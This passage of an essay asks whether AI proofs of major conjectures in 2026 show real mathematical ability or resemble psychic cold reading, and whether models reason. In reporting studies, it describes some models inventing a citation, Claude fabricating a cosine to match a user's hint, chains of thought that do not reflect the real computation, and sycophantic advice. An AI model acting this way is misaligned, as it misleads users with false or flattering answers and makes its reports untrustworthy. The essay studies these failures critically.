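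Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the whole second round themselves, as described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The people who contributed problems could not work for AI companies, or discuss the problems with a chatbot unless its provider kept no record. The organisers first tried candidate problems on several models, and dropped two because the models had found published results that led quickly to a solution. Each system then had 24 hours and no human contact during the test. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers, which were labelled with code names. The rules for the October round were similar, and First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system.

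| Round | Who ran the test | Human help | Best public model on its own | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The entrants | Not ruled out | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 (Google) |
| June 2026 | First Proof | None | 4 or 5 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
| October 2026 | First Proof | None | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

ProofCouncil, a program built by a team led from Zurich, calls several companies' models many times and has them check one another's work. The scores come from small samples of different problems, so their exact values mean little. But neither hot reading nor a company's hidden experts can explain them.

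The referees' reports from June also show how a model can benefit from a known answer to a different question. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved a famous problem about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. The problem had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it on and off for about four. For First Proof he wrote a variant to which his published theorem didn't directly apply. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of them reused his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism in a human author.

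Another answer resembled hot reading, except that the model didn't have the information it appeared to use. Asked to prove a result in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a proposition to an earlier paper by the man who had set the problem, and derived the result from it in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such proposition.

ProofCouncil's answer to the fifth problem is much better evidence of ability. The problem concerned a heat equation with random disturbances, and the mathematicians who set it had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil can't have copied their proof, which was unpublished and took a different route. Its own proof also established something slightly stronger along the way, and three referees rated it essentially flawless.

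### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is the strongest control against known answers, because it has no known solution to leak. But the Erdős episode showed that a problem may be listed as open only because the person keeping the list hasn't seen the paper that solves it. This is a risk with obscure problems, but not with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years, and thousands of published results assumed it, so somebody would have noticed an earlier proof.

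The solution to an open problem may still use known methods. One of the papers in OpenAI's October release proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, but nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one commentator rated its originality as "nothing much". But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had expected a result this strong before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

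Combining known methods is clearly more than hot reading, whether or not it amounts to reasoning. A hot reader can only repeat what is in the file, while a detective could use Jim's obituary to work out something true that his family had never known.

### Clever Hans

Psychics also get answers from the person in front of them. When the person nods or frowns, the psychic adjusts the reading. This is called cueing, and people often do it without realising.

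The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in 1904 by answering questions with taps of his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. Hans could apparently add, work with fractions and tell the date. He answered strangers correctly even when von Osten was away, and a commission of 13 people, including a zoo director and a circus manager, found no trick.

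The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did. For example, two people would each whisper a number to Hans, so that neither of them knew the sum. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer and less than one time in ten otherwise. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst watched the questioners and found that they leaned forward very slightly when Hans began tapping and straightened up when he reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when they straightened up. Pfungst later played the part of the horse, tapping while visitors thought of a number, and nearly all of them unknowingly showed him when to stop.

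Like the young Hyman reading palms, von Osten had sincerely believed in what he was doing and had not been cheating. Hans had a real ability too, but it was reading movements so small that few animals could read them, rather than doing arithmetic.

Pfungst's control was a questioner who didn't know the answer. An open problem provides that control automatically, at least for the proof. Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so they could have cued a "yes", but not a proof they didn't have. A proof also requires far more information than Hans's answers, for which he needed only one signal, telling him when to stop. The proof imagined earlier has 100 steps with ten plausible moves at each, which makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A questioner who could only nod or shake his head would need at least 332 well-chosen signals to pick out the right one, because 2³³² is about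 10¹⁰⁰.

A mathematician working with a chatbot can type whole ideas rather than just nod, so the Clever Hans comparison may underestimate how much help a model gets.

### Who found the Riemann proof?

Levent Alpöge acknowledges that he gave Claude a great deal of help. By his own account, he had been preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. In the autumn of 2026, he found that two very different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem. He decided to combine them and steered Claude towards a setting where something similar might work for the full hypothesis. He says Claude far outpaced him from there.

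According to Maier, Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method uses polynomials with repeated zeros, such as (x − 3)², which has a double zero at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating one with a chain of operations called theta lifts, whose length would be roughly the square root of the number of terms in a certain sum over primes. For a sum with a million terms, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

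Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. This is strong evidence against cueing, because he could hardly have steered Claude step by step through mathematics he didn't understand. But the account is his alone, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Maier notes that Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. Mathematicians also have a strong motive to claim the best ideas for themselves, yet he credited Claude with the best one here. His account is probably right in outline, but other people would need a full transcript to judge how much he and Claude each contributed.

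The proof therefore supports the claim that a model can find major new mathematics when an expert chooses the direction. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone. First Proof's last two rounds provide evidence about that, but from much smaller problems.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result is about help that the human says he never offered. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, gives the background. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster published their progress on 8 September, hours before OpenAI announced its solution. Three of their results had already been verified in Lean, and he held back a fourth because the check hadn't finished.

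Buckmaster had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in his research, and he alleges that this work influenced the direction OpenAI took (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*). OpenAI denies any connection with other people's research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). It also says that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced its model (Live Science, September 2026, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*).

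If Buckmaster's allegation is true, this was closer to hot reading than to cueing, since OpenAI would have obtained the information beforehand and not said so. Nobody outside the company can check without its training records and internal messages. Until someone independent sees them, the Navier–Stokes result is poor evidence that a model can choose a promising approach without human help. It is much better evidence that a model can carry out such an approach, since the model finished the proof even on Buckmaster's account. The journalist Kai Williams reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge have since announced a stronger result, also with a great deal of help from AI.

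None of this affects whether the proofs are correct, which anyone with the file can check. Establishing who produced them requires transcripts, logs and witnesses. Mathematicians have started publishing Lean-checked code as a time-stamp to show that they had a result by a certain date, but this doesn't show where they got the idea.

### Three thousand tries

A developer could also do what a psychic does by shotgunning, and make many attempts in the hope that one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to share the same mistakes, so it might need more. Still, a company that could afford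 3,000 attempts could probably announce a solution from a model that fails 99.9 per cent of the time.

The medium who offered 72 names in one show also relied on making many guesses, but somebody in that audience wanted to hear from a relative and would have accepted a near miss, whereas a proof assistant will reject all 3,000 attempts if none is valid.

A less reliable judge makes repeated attempts risky, especially when the model usually fails. In 3,000 attempts, the model would produce about three correct proofs. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the others, it would let through about 30 bad ones, so ten out of every eleven accepted proofs would be wrong.

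Language models can do some of this checking themselves. When Balunovic and colleagues tested six public models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each model wrote 32 proofs for every answer and chose one through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored highest, at 38 per cent. A judge who looked at some of the 32 proofs estimated that the scores would have been below 10 per cent without this selection. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors. The models apparently selected for accuracy over polish, whereas a psychic's client does the opposite.

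### Why random text would never pass

Typing at random would eventually produce a proof too, but even one of 200 characters would probably take far longer than the age of the universe. If Lean code uses 50 different characters, there are 50²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁰, strings of that length. Even if a trillion of them were valid proofs of the theorem, a program typing at random would need about 10³²⁸ tries on average. At a billion billion strings per second, a computer running since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

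A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore much better than it sounds. Training must have made valid proofs enormously more likely than chance for the model to succeed that often. Generic text that might suit any theorem would do no better than random typing.

When an answer is short, it can be found largely by trying many candidates, as in Lander and Parkin's search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that an AI found a counterexample in a similar way. But according to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which have no short list of candidates to try.

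### Failures and cost

Unreported failures don't make a proof less correct, but they do affect what we can infer from it about the model. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes this point by stating that some AI tools will, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. Until someone specifies the tools, expense, supervision, tasks and success rate, two people can agree that "AI can do mathematics" and mean very different things.

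Marcus complained in May that OpenAI had reported its model's successes without saying how many problems the model had attempted. OpenAI partly filled this gap in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so 372 results make a rate of roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as complete solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6 per cent. That is remarkable for open problems that had defeated specialists, but anyone who saw only the successes would badly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next one.

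Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The results came from an internal model, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* acknowledges, so other people can't repeat the attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, including them would raise the cost per result nearly elevenfold, to about $1,100 to $11,000. That may still be cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

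Developers can also choose which problems to announce. A company that quietly tries a hundred famous problems and solves the two that happen to suit its model will look better than it is. One safeguard is to name the problem in advance, as a fair test of a psychic requires a prediction before the event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis passes this test. For decades people had named it as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so nobody picked it afterwards as an easy win. Kai Williams reports that a panel of forecasters with good records had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

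Another answer is to choose the problems at random, as Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They sampled 200 conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. They gave each one to an OpenAI model with a simple prompt and no mathematical hints, and passed any failures to a stronger model, with up to three attempts in all. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84 per cent of these passed review by another copy of the same model. If the median costs are typical, the whole experiment cost about $400, or just over $3 for each proposed solution.

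This result is weaker than it looks, because no expert checked the solutions and models do not check proofs reliably. The model reviewers also classed about 60 per cent of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have tried them early on. Some relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture with a graph that had one point and no lines, and labelled this a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed the conjecture almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. This is similar to a psychic scoring a hit because the question was vague. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the famous results are flukes from models that otherwise fail at research mathematics.

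| Result | Human help | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | An expert chose the direction | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Disputed | Not disclosed | 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| OpenAI's October release | Prompts published for ten proofs | 372 of about 4,000 problems, some only in part | Perhaps $100 to $1,000 per result |
| GPT-6 Astra in First Proof | None | 7 of 10 | $36 for all ten |
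| Random conjectures | None | 125 of 200, not checked by experts | About $3 per proposed solution |

The table has the least information about the most famous results. Its most complete row is for First Proof, which also provides the most direct evidence against the charge of shotgunning. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system got one attempt at each question. ProofCouncil makes many calls to its models internally, so the run that produced its nine solutions cost $1,888. GPT-6 Astra answered on its own for about $3.60 a problem. The organisers also deducted marks for wrong answers, so wild guessing would have lowered its score.

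Failures matter most to the people who have to sort through them. A proof assistant can reject a bad formal proof with almost no human effort, so a model that fails nine times in ten can still be very useful. First Proof had to bring together 30 specialists for two days to grade its prose proofs, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI's solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task". A user with neither a proof assistant nor a specialist usually sees just one answer and can't tell whether it is correct.

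## Whether a correct proof shows that the model reasons

Suppose a model's proof is correct, nobody gave the model the idea, and it needed only one attempt. The model could still have reached the proof by a process that doesn't deserve to be called reasoning.

### Correct answers, abilities and reasoning

A parrot, a pocket calculator and a schoolgirl are each asked for 47 × 38. The parrot says "1,786" because that is the only number it has learned to say. The calculator also gives 1,786, and would get any similar multiplication right. The girl works out 47 × 40, subtracts 47 × 2 and gets 1,786. All three answers are correct, but only the calculator and the girl can reliably multiply. Most people would add that only the girl reasoned, because she understood why each step followed.

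Bjarnason's essay denies that chatbots have any of this, and calls their apparent reasoning an illusion. A checked proof answers only part of that.

| Claim about a model | The psychic comparison | A checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Its output is correct | Denies it, apart from generic statements and lucky guesses | Establishes it for that output |
| It has a reliable ability | Denies it | Supports it, if we know how often the model fails |
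| It reasons or understands | Denies it | Leaves it open |

The best evidence of a reliable ability is a success rate on new problems, such as GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten in First Proof. But a good success rate may not carry over to problems that look easier. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vatter gave ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model from 2025, a problem that he sets for first-year students. The task is to prove that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor above 1. The model used the fact that neighbouring numbers never share such a factor, and sorted the list into n neighbouring pairs with one number left over. If two chosen numbers come from the same pair, the proof is done, so the only remaining case is one number from each pair plus the leftover. This case is easy, because the choice must include 1 or 2,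 and the leftover is odd, so it shares no factor with either. In dozens of attempts, the model never finished the proof. Sometimes it wrote that an odd number shares no factor with any even number, which is false for 9 and 6.

Yet the same model correctly outlined a proof that half of all primes have the form x² + 3y², as 7 does (2² + 3 × 1²). Students need years of coursework to do this, and Vatter can't imagine one who could do it and still make the mistake about odd numbers. We can safely assume that a person who does advanced work has grasped the basics, but we can't assume this of the model, so researchers have to measure a model's ability separately for each kind of problem. A slower version of GPT-5 did solve the first-year problem, but only after writing much the same faulty proof, spotting the flaw and starting again.

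### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that language models solve hard problems. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine when it asked about the unit distance result. But he doubts that the models reason. His working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He suggests that a model, trained on vast numbers of worked solutions, responds to a new problem by producing text that resembles steps from similar solutions and combining it into a plausible answer, which a checker may then accept. Kambhampati compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

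This hypothesis would explain why models have improved so much in mathematics and code, where a program can reward the right result. It also suggests that models will fail when a problem needs more steps than their training prepared them for. But it is vague about how models join pieces of old proofs. Most ways of joining them would produce an invalid step, and if a model regularly finds a valid one, calling that "approximate retrieval" doesn't explain how.

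Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute warns that models may be right for the wrong reasons. Schoolchildren sometimes simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and correctly get 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. In Mitchell's own research, models solved some visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. She wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust their later answers.

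Her warning applies most directly to a model that supplies only a final number. A proof includes the steps that support its conclusion, and if Lean accepts it, the theorem follows from those steps, however the model produced them. The process that produced the proof may still be a poor guide to how the model will do elsewhere, especially on questions where nobody can check the answer.

### What the chain of thought contributes

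*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. The team trained a small model to find paths through mazes, using 500,000 examples that each contained a maze, a record of a standard search program exploring it, and a correct path. They trained a second model on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the records, so that each one described the search of a different maze. The first model found a valid path through 79.9 per cent of new mazes. The second found one through 83.3 per cent, although the record it wrote before each path never fitted the maze. A third model, trained without records, succeeded on 10.0 per cent.

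The team swapped the records in the training data, not while the models were answering. The second model had therefore learned to write an irrelevant record followed by a correct path, and must have worked out the path in some way the record didn't show. The team also trained another model on checkable answers, rewarding it only for correct paths. Its success rate rose from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

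Valmeekam and colleagues also found some support for Kambhampati's idea that models are limited by the length of the solutions they trained on. One model solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes when the search was no longer than the longest in its training, but only 16.2 per cent when the search was roughly 15 to 30 per cent longer than that.

These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so the results may not apply to a model that writes proofs. But the team got broadly similar results from Qwen3 8B, a larger model that already had general training. Kambhampati's group draws a firm conclusion in the title of its position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they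 call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) replaced a model's written reasoning with dots. The model received a list of short strings of digits and had to decide whether any three of them added up to a multiple of ten in every position, as (1, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 5) do. It couldn't do this when it had to answer immediately, but it was right every time when a row of dots came first. On a second task, it reached 94 per cent accuracy with dots. A dot contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model another place to calculate. The model had only 34 million parameters and needed special training to use the dots. Two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them.

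Dots can't replace words for every problem. A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers, and it can calculate at many dots in parallel. But a dot can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written number can. Pfau and colleagues point out that dots therefore can't be expected to help with some problems where each step depends on the one before, such as tracking a long series of shuffles. A long proof probably has many such steps, so the words may matter more there.

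In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied eleven open models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, made the model answer at once, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two results to score the step. They called a step decorative if it scored half a percentage point or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. In Nemotron, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps did little harm, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly made the answers worse.

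A decorative step can still be a sensible check. If you add up a restaurant bill twice and get the same total, the second sum hasn't changed your answer, but it could have. Zhao and colleagues partly meet this objection by altering the earlier steps, since a real check should then recover the right answer. In some cases the model ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. But a strong model may be able to solve many of these problems with very little writing, which would make most of the steps unnecessary. In a research problem, fewer of the steps might be decorative.

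The three experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer. They are much weaker evidence that the model didn't reason, because people also solve problems silently and then describe their thinking badly. None of the experiments used the unreleased models behind the famous proofs of 2026, and the companies keep the workings of those models secret.

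### Bubeck's reply

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a well-known 2025 paper from Apple was "wrong". Apple's researchers had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right about that paper, but he wasn't answering the experiments with mazes, dots and altered steps. The age of the models is a fair objection to the first two but a poor one to the third, because Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps in models much newer than those Apple tested.

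Kambhampati and Mitchell both point out that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output, which could account for some of its success. Bubeck implied that the unit distance proof needed no such help, saying that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought for anyone to read, but OpenAI actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. If Bubeck is right about Lean, a proof assistant can't have produced this success by rejecting the model's bad attempts. But outsiders can't use the summary to test his claim that the model was "reasoning like a human would".

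Perhaps the word "reasoning" doesn't matter much. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not", and Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do. One could go further and say that any process which reliably yields new, correct proofs is reasoning in the sense that matters. To write such proofs, a process has to be sensitive to what follows from what in cases nobody has already worked out for it. We credit mathematicians with reasoning on much the same evidence, without examining how their brains work.

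This is a reasonable way to use the word, provided we don't attach other expectations to it. When we call a mathematician a good reasoner, we also expect her to solve first-year problems and to notice when she has written nonsense. Vatter's example suggests that we can't yet expect this of every model that can do advanced number theory.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of its internal activity estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95, so the model had not simply memorised the total. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer,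 Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The same research found a simple chain of inference. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated an internal representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude had merely memorised "Austin" as the answer, the replacement should have made no difference.

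Another result is harder to reconcile with the view that models reason. The researchers gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the hint and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because five times 0.8 is 4. The true value is about 0.76. Joan's tarot reader also fitted a story to a conclusion someone else had supplied, turning a vague remark about the chest into a message from Jim after hearing about his heart attack.

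The comparison with cold reading is accurate here, but it doesn't describe everything Claude does. When a problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Claude actually calculated it, and misleading hints didn't change the result. A request for a proof is also a hint, since it implies that the statement is true, and this may be part of why models write proofs of false statements. Mathematicians often work backwards from a conclusion too, which is harmless if every step passes a check, but Claude's invented cosine would have failed one.

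Newer work has found other ways that models calculate. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotation, much as a clock's hour hand moves from nine to two when it is turned forward five hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that handles addition for days, months and other quantities. Researchers could change the model's behaviour by altering the circles on which it represents these quantities. A procedure that works for months as well as plain numbers looks more like a general method than like retrieving a similar example.

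In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) decoded what models calculate while processing dots. They used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no special training with dots and are roughly 20,000 to 30,000 times the size of the model that Pfau and colleagues trained. On short systems of equations, adding dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. Other questions required sums, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The researchers could see the first number appear in the model's internal activity, then the second, and then the total just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, it had typically found both numbers but failed to add them.

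Their method recovered the hidden values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. To find out whether this activity affected the answers, they copied it from one system of equations into another. The answer changed about 35 per cent of the time, and in 6 per cent of cases it became the answer to the system the activity came from. This counts against any simple version of approximate retrieval. A model may well retrieve the atomic number of tungsten, but it still has to do the addition. The equations involved no facts to retrieve, because the model had to calculate every value from the question.

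All these tasks are much smaller than a research proof. Anthropic's 2025 method captured only a fraction of the model's calculations, and researchers needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods it could test on practical tasks.

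Anthropic has since tried a more direct approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training Claude to put its internal activity into words, then testing each description by having a second copy of Claude reconstruct the activity from it. Anthropic also reports an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts which don't appear in Claude's output. This work makes it harder to argue that there is nothing behind the text. But it doesn't show how a model found any of the famous proofs, so some more sophisticated form of approximate retrieval is still a possible explanation.

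### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour without any intelligence of its own. Its makers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into that time. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that all the intelligence belonged to the machine's makers.

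A machine that looked up proofs in a table of theorems could reliably supply correct ones without reasoning. A model's ability to reliably produce correct proofs therefore doesn't guarantee that it reasons.

No real language model could work like this. There are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if only one string in a billion billion made sense, the table would need 10⁶² entries, and Kimi K2 has about 10¹² parameters. The makers would also need to know what to write in the table. Nobody had a disproof of the unit distance conjecture to put there before May 2026, and the makers would have been very unlikely to find one by typing at random.

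A model that finds new proofs must be doing something much more efficient than looking them up. Block had specified exactly how his machine worked, so he could say that it doesn't reason. We know much less about how a language model finds a proof, so we can't use his argument to settle whether the model reasons.

### Behaviour as evidence

Block's machine shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but the behaviour could still be evidence of it. Similarly, wet streets are usually good evidence of rain, even though somebody may have washed them.

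Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) points out that Turing also mentioned the oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport distinguishes between an ordinary person who has a friendly chat with a machine and an expert who probes it for weaknesses. Joan was the ordinary person in this comparison, while a specialist who looks for the false step in a proof is much closer to the expert.

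Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. This may be true of the social effects of chatbots, since people will act on their advice whether or not the chatbots are intelligent. But it doesn't help us assess the comparison with psychics, because Joan wrongly believed that her reader was psychic.

Some sceptics go further and deny that behaviour is any evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the machine could have it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in several well-known criticisms of AI. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, argue that language models lack any connection between words and the things they refer to, so fluent text is no reason to think the models understand it. Marcus has used a similar argument about an AI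 that played the video game Breakout. The AI seemed to have discovered that tunnelling through a wall was the best tactic, but similar systems failed when researchers made small changes to the games.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because people readily see minds where there are none, but Rushing argues that it has an absurd consequence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model can't reason without some special feature, such as a connection between words and things. The model has a 20 per cent chance of having the feature and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of reasoning. The overall chance that it reasons is then 10 per cent.

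Now the model passes a hard test. If we knew that it had the feature, this result might raise the chance that it reasons from 50 to 80 per cent. But we don't know, so under the rule the result is not evidence, and the overall chance that the model reasons must stay at 10 per cent. That is possible only if the chance that it has the feature falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent, since 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. Passing the test would then be evidence that the model lacks the feature that was supposed to help it pass.

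Rushing recommends abandoning the rule and revising our theories in the light of what models do. Behaviour is weak evidence of an ability only if things without the ability often behave in the same way. This seems true of friendly conversation, because even Weizenbaum's simple program gave people the impression that it understood them. But things that can't do mathematics rarely prove famous conjectures, so a sceptic can't dismiss such a proof as weak evidence of mathematical ability.

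A new proof is strong evidence that a model can find proofs, but weaker evidence that it reasons, because a sufficiently good approximate retriever might have found the same proof. Tests on problems unlike anything in the training data would be more informative, as would a detailed account of what happens inside a model while it works on a long proof.

A critic can consistently deny that language models reason, but cold reading doesn't explain the proofs whichever theory is right. A cold reader's accuracy comes from the client, as when Joan supplied the uncle, his name and his illness. Kambhampati denies that models reason, but in his theory a correct proof still comes from the model and its training. Even Block's machine, which doesn't reason at all, would give a mathematician a specific proof that was correct before anyone read it.

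## What success in mathematics says about ordinary conversation

A critic can accept that language models solve hard mathematical problems and still keep most of the comparison with psychics. Few people ask a chatbot for a proof, while many want advice, comfort or an opinion, which no proof assistant can check. Craig (2026) reports that roughly one in three US adults turn to chatbots about personal matters. The person who asked judges whether the answer is good, and training on human ratings has already favoured answers that people like. Success in proving theorems therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's advice about leaving a spouse is more than agreeable text.

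In *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem*, Gotlib, who read tarot cards as a teenage magician, lists Hyman's 13 rules for cold readers and finds that chatbots follow most of them. Chatbots sound confident, listen well, flatter clients and "always" tell them what they want to hear. But a good doctor also sounds confident, listens well and knows the statistics, so most of the rules don't distinguish a fraud from an expert. The rules about flattery do, and researchers have measured how closely chatbots follow them.

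### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The team also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted against the poster every time, but the models found the poster not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

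Random guessing would have done about as well on the quarrels, so that figure could reflect poor judgement rather than flattery. The requests for advice are better evidence of flattery, because the models favoured the user more than people did, but Gotlib's "always" is still much too strong.

The 51 per cent also limits how much anyone can learn from a chatbot's support. Suppose Joan has quarrelled with her sister and is equally likely to be right or wrong, taking the forum's standards as correct. Even if a chatbot backed everybody who was right, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.51, or about 2, so its support would raise the chance that she was right from 50 to 66 per cent. Criticism would be stronger evidence. If the chatbot criticised only 5 per cent of people who were right (an invented figure), the ratio would be 0.49 divided by 0.05, or about 10, and its criticism would raise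 the chance that she was wrong from 50 to 91 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how this agreement affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had sided against them, and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the team had set up to be sycophantic or not.

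| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the other one | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
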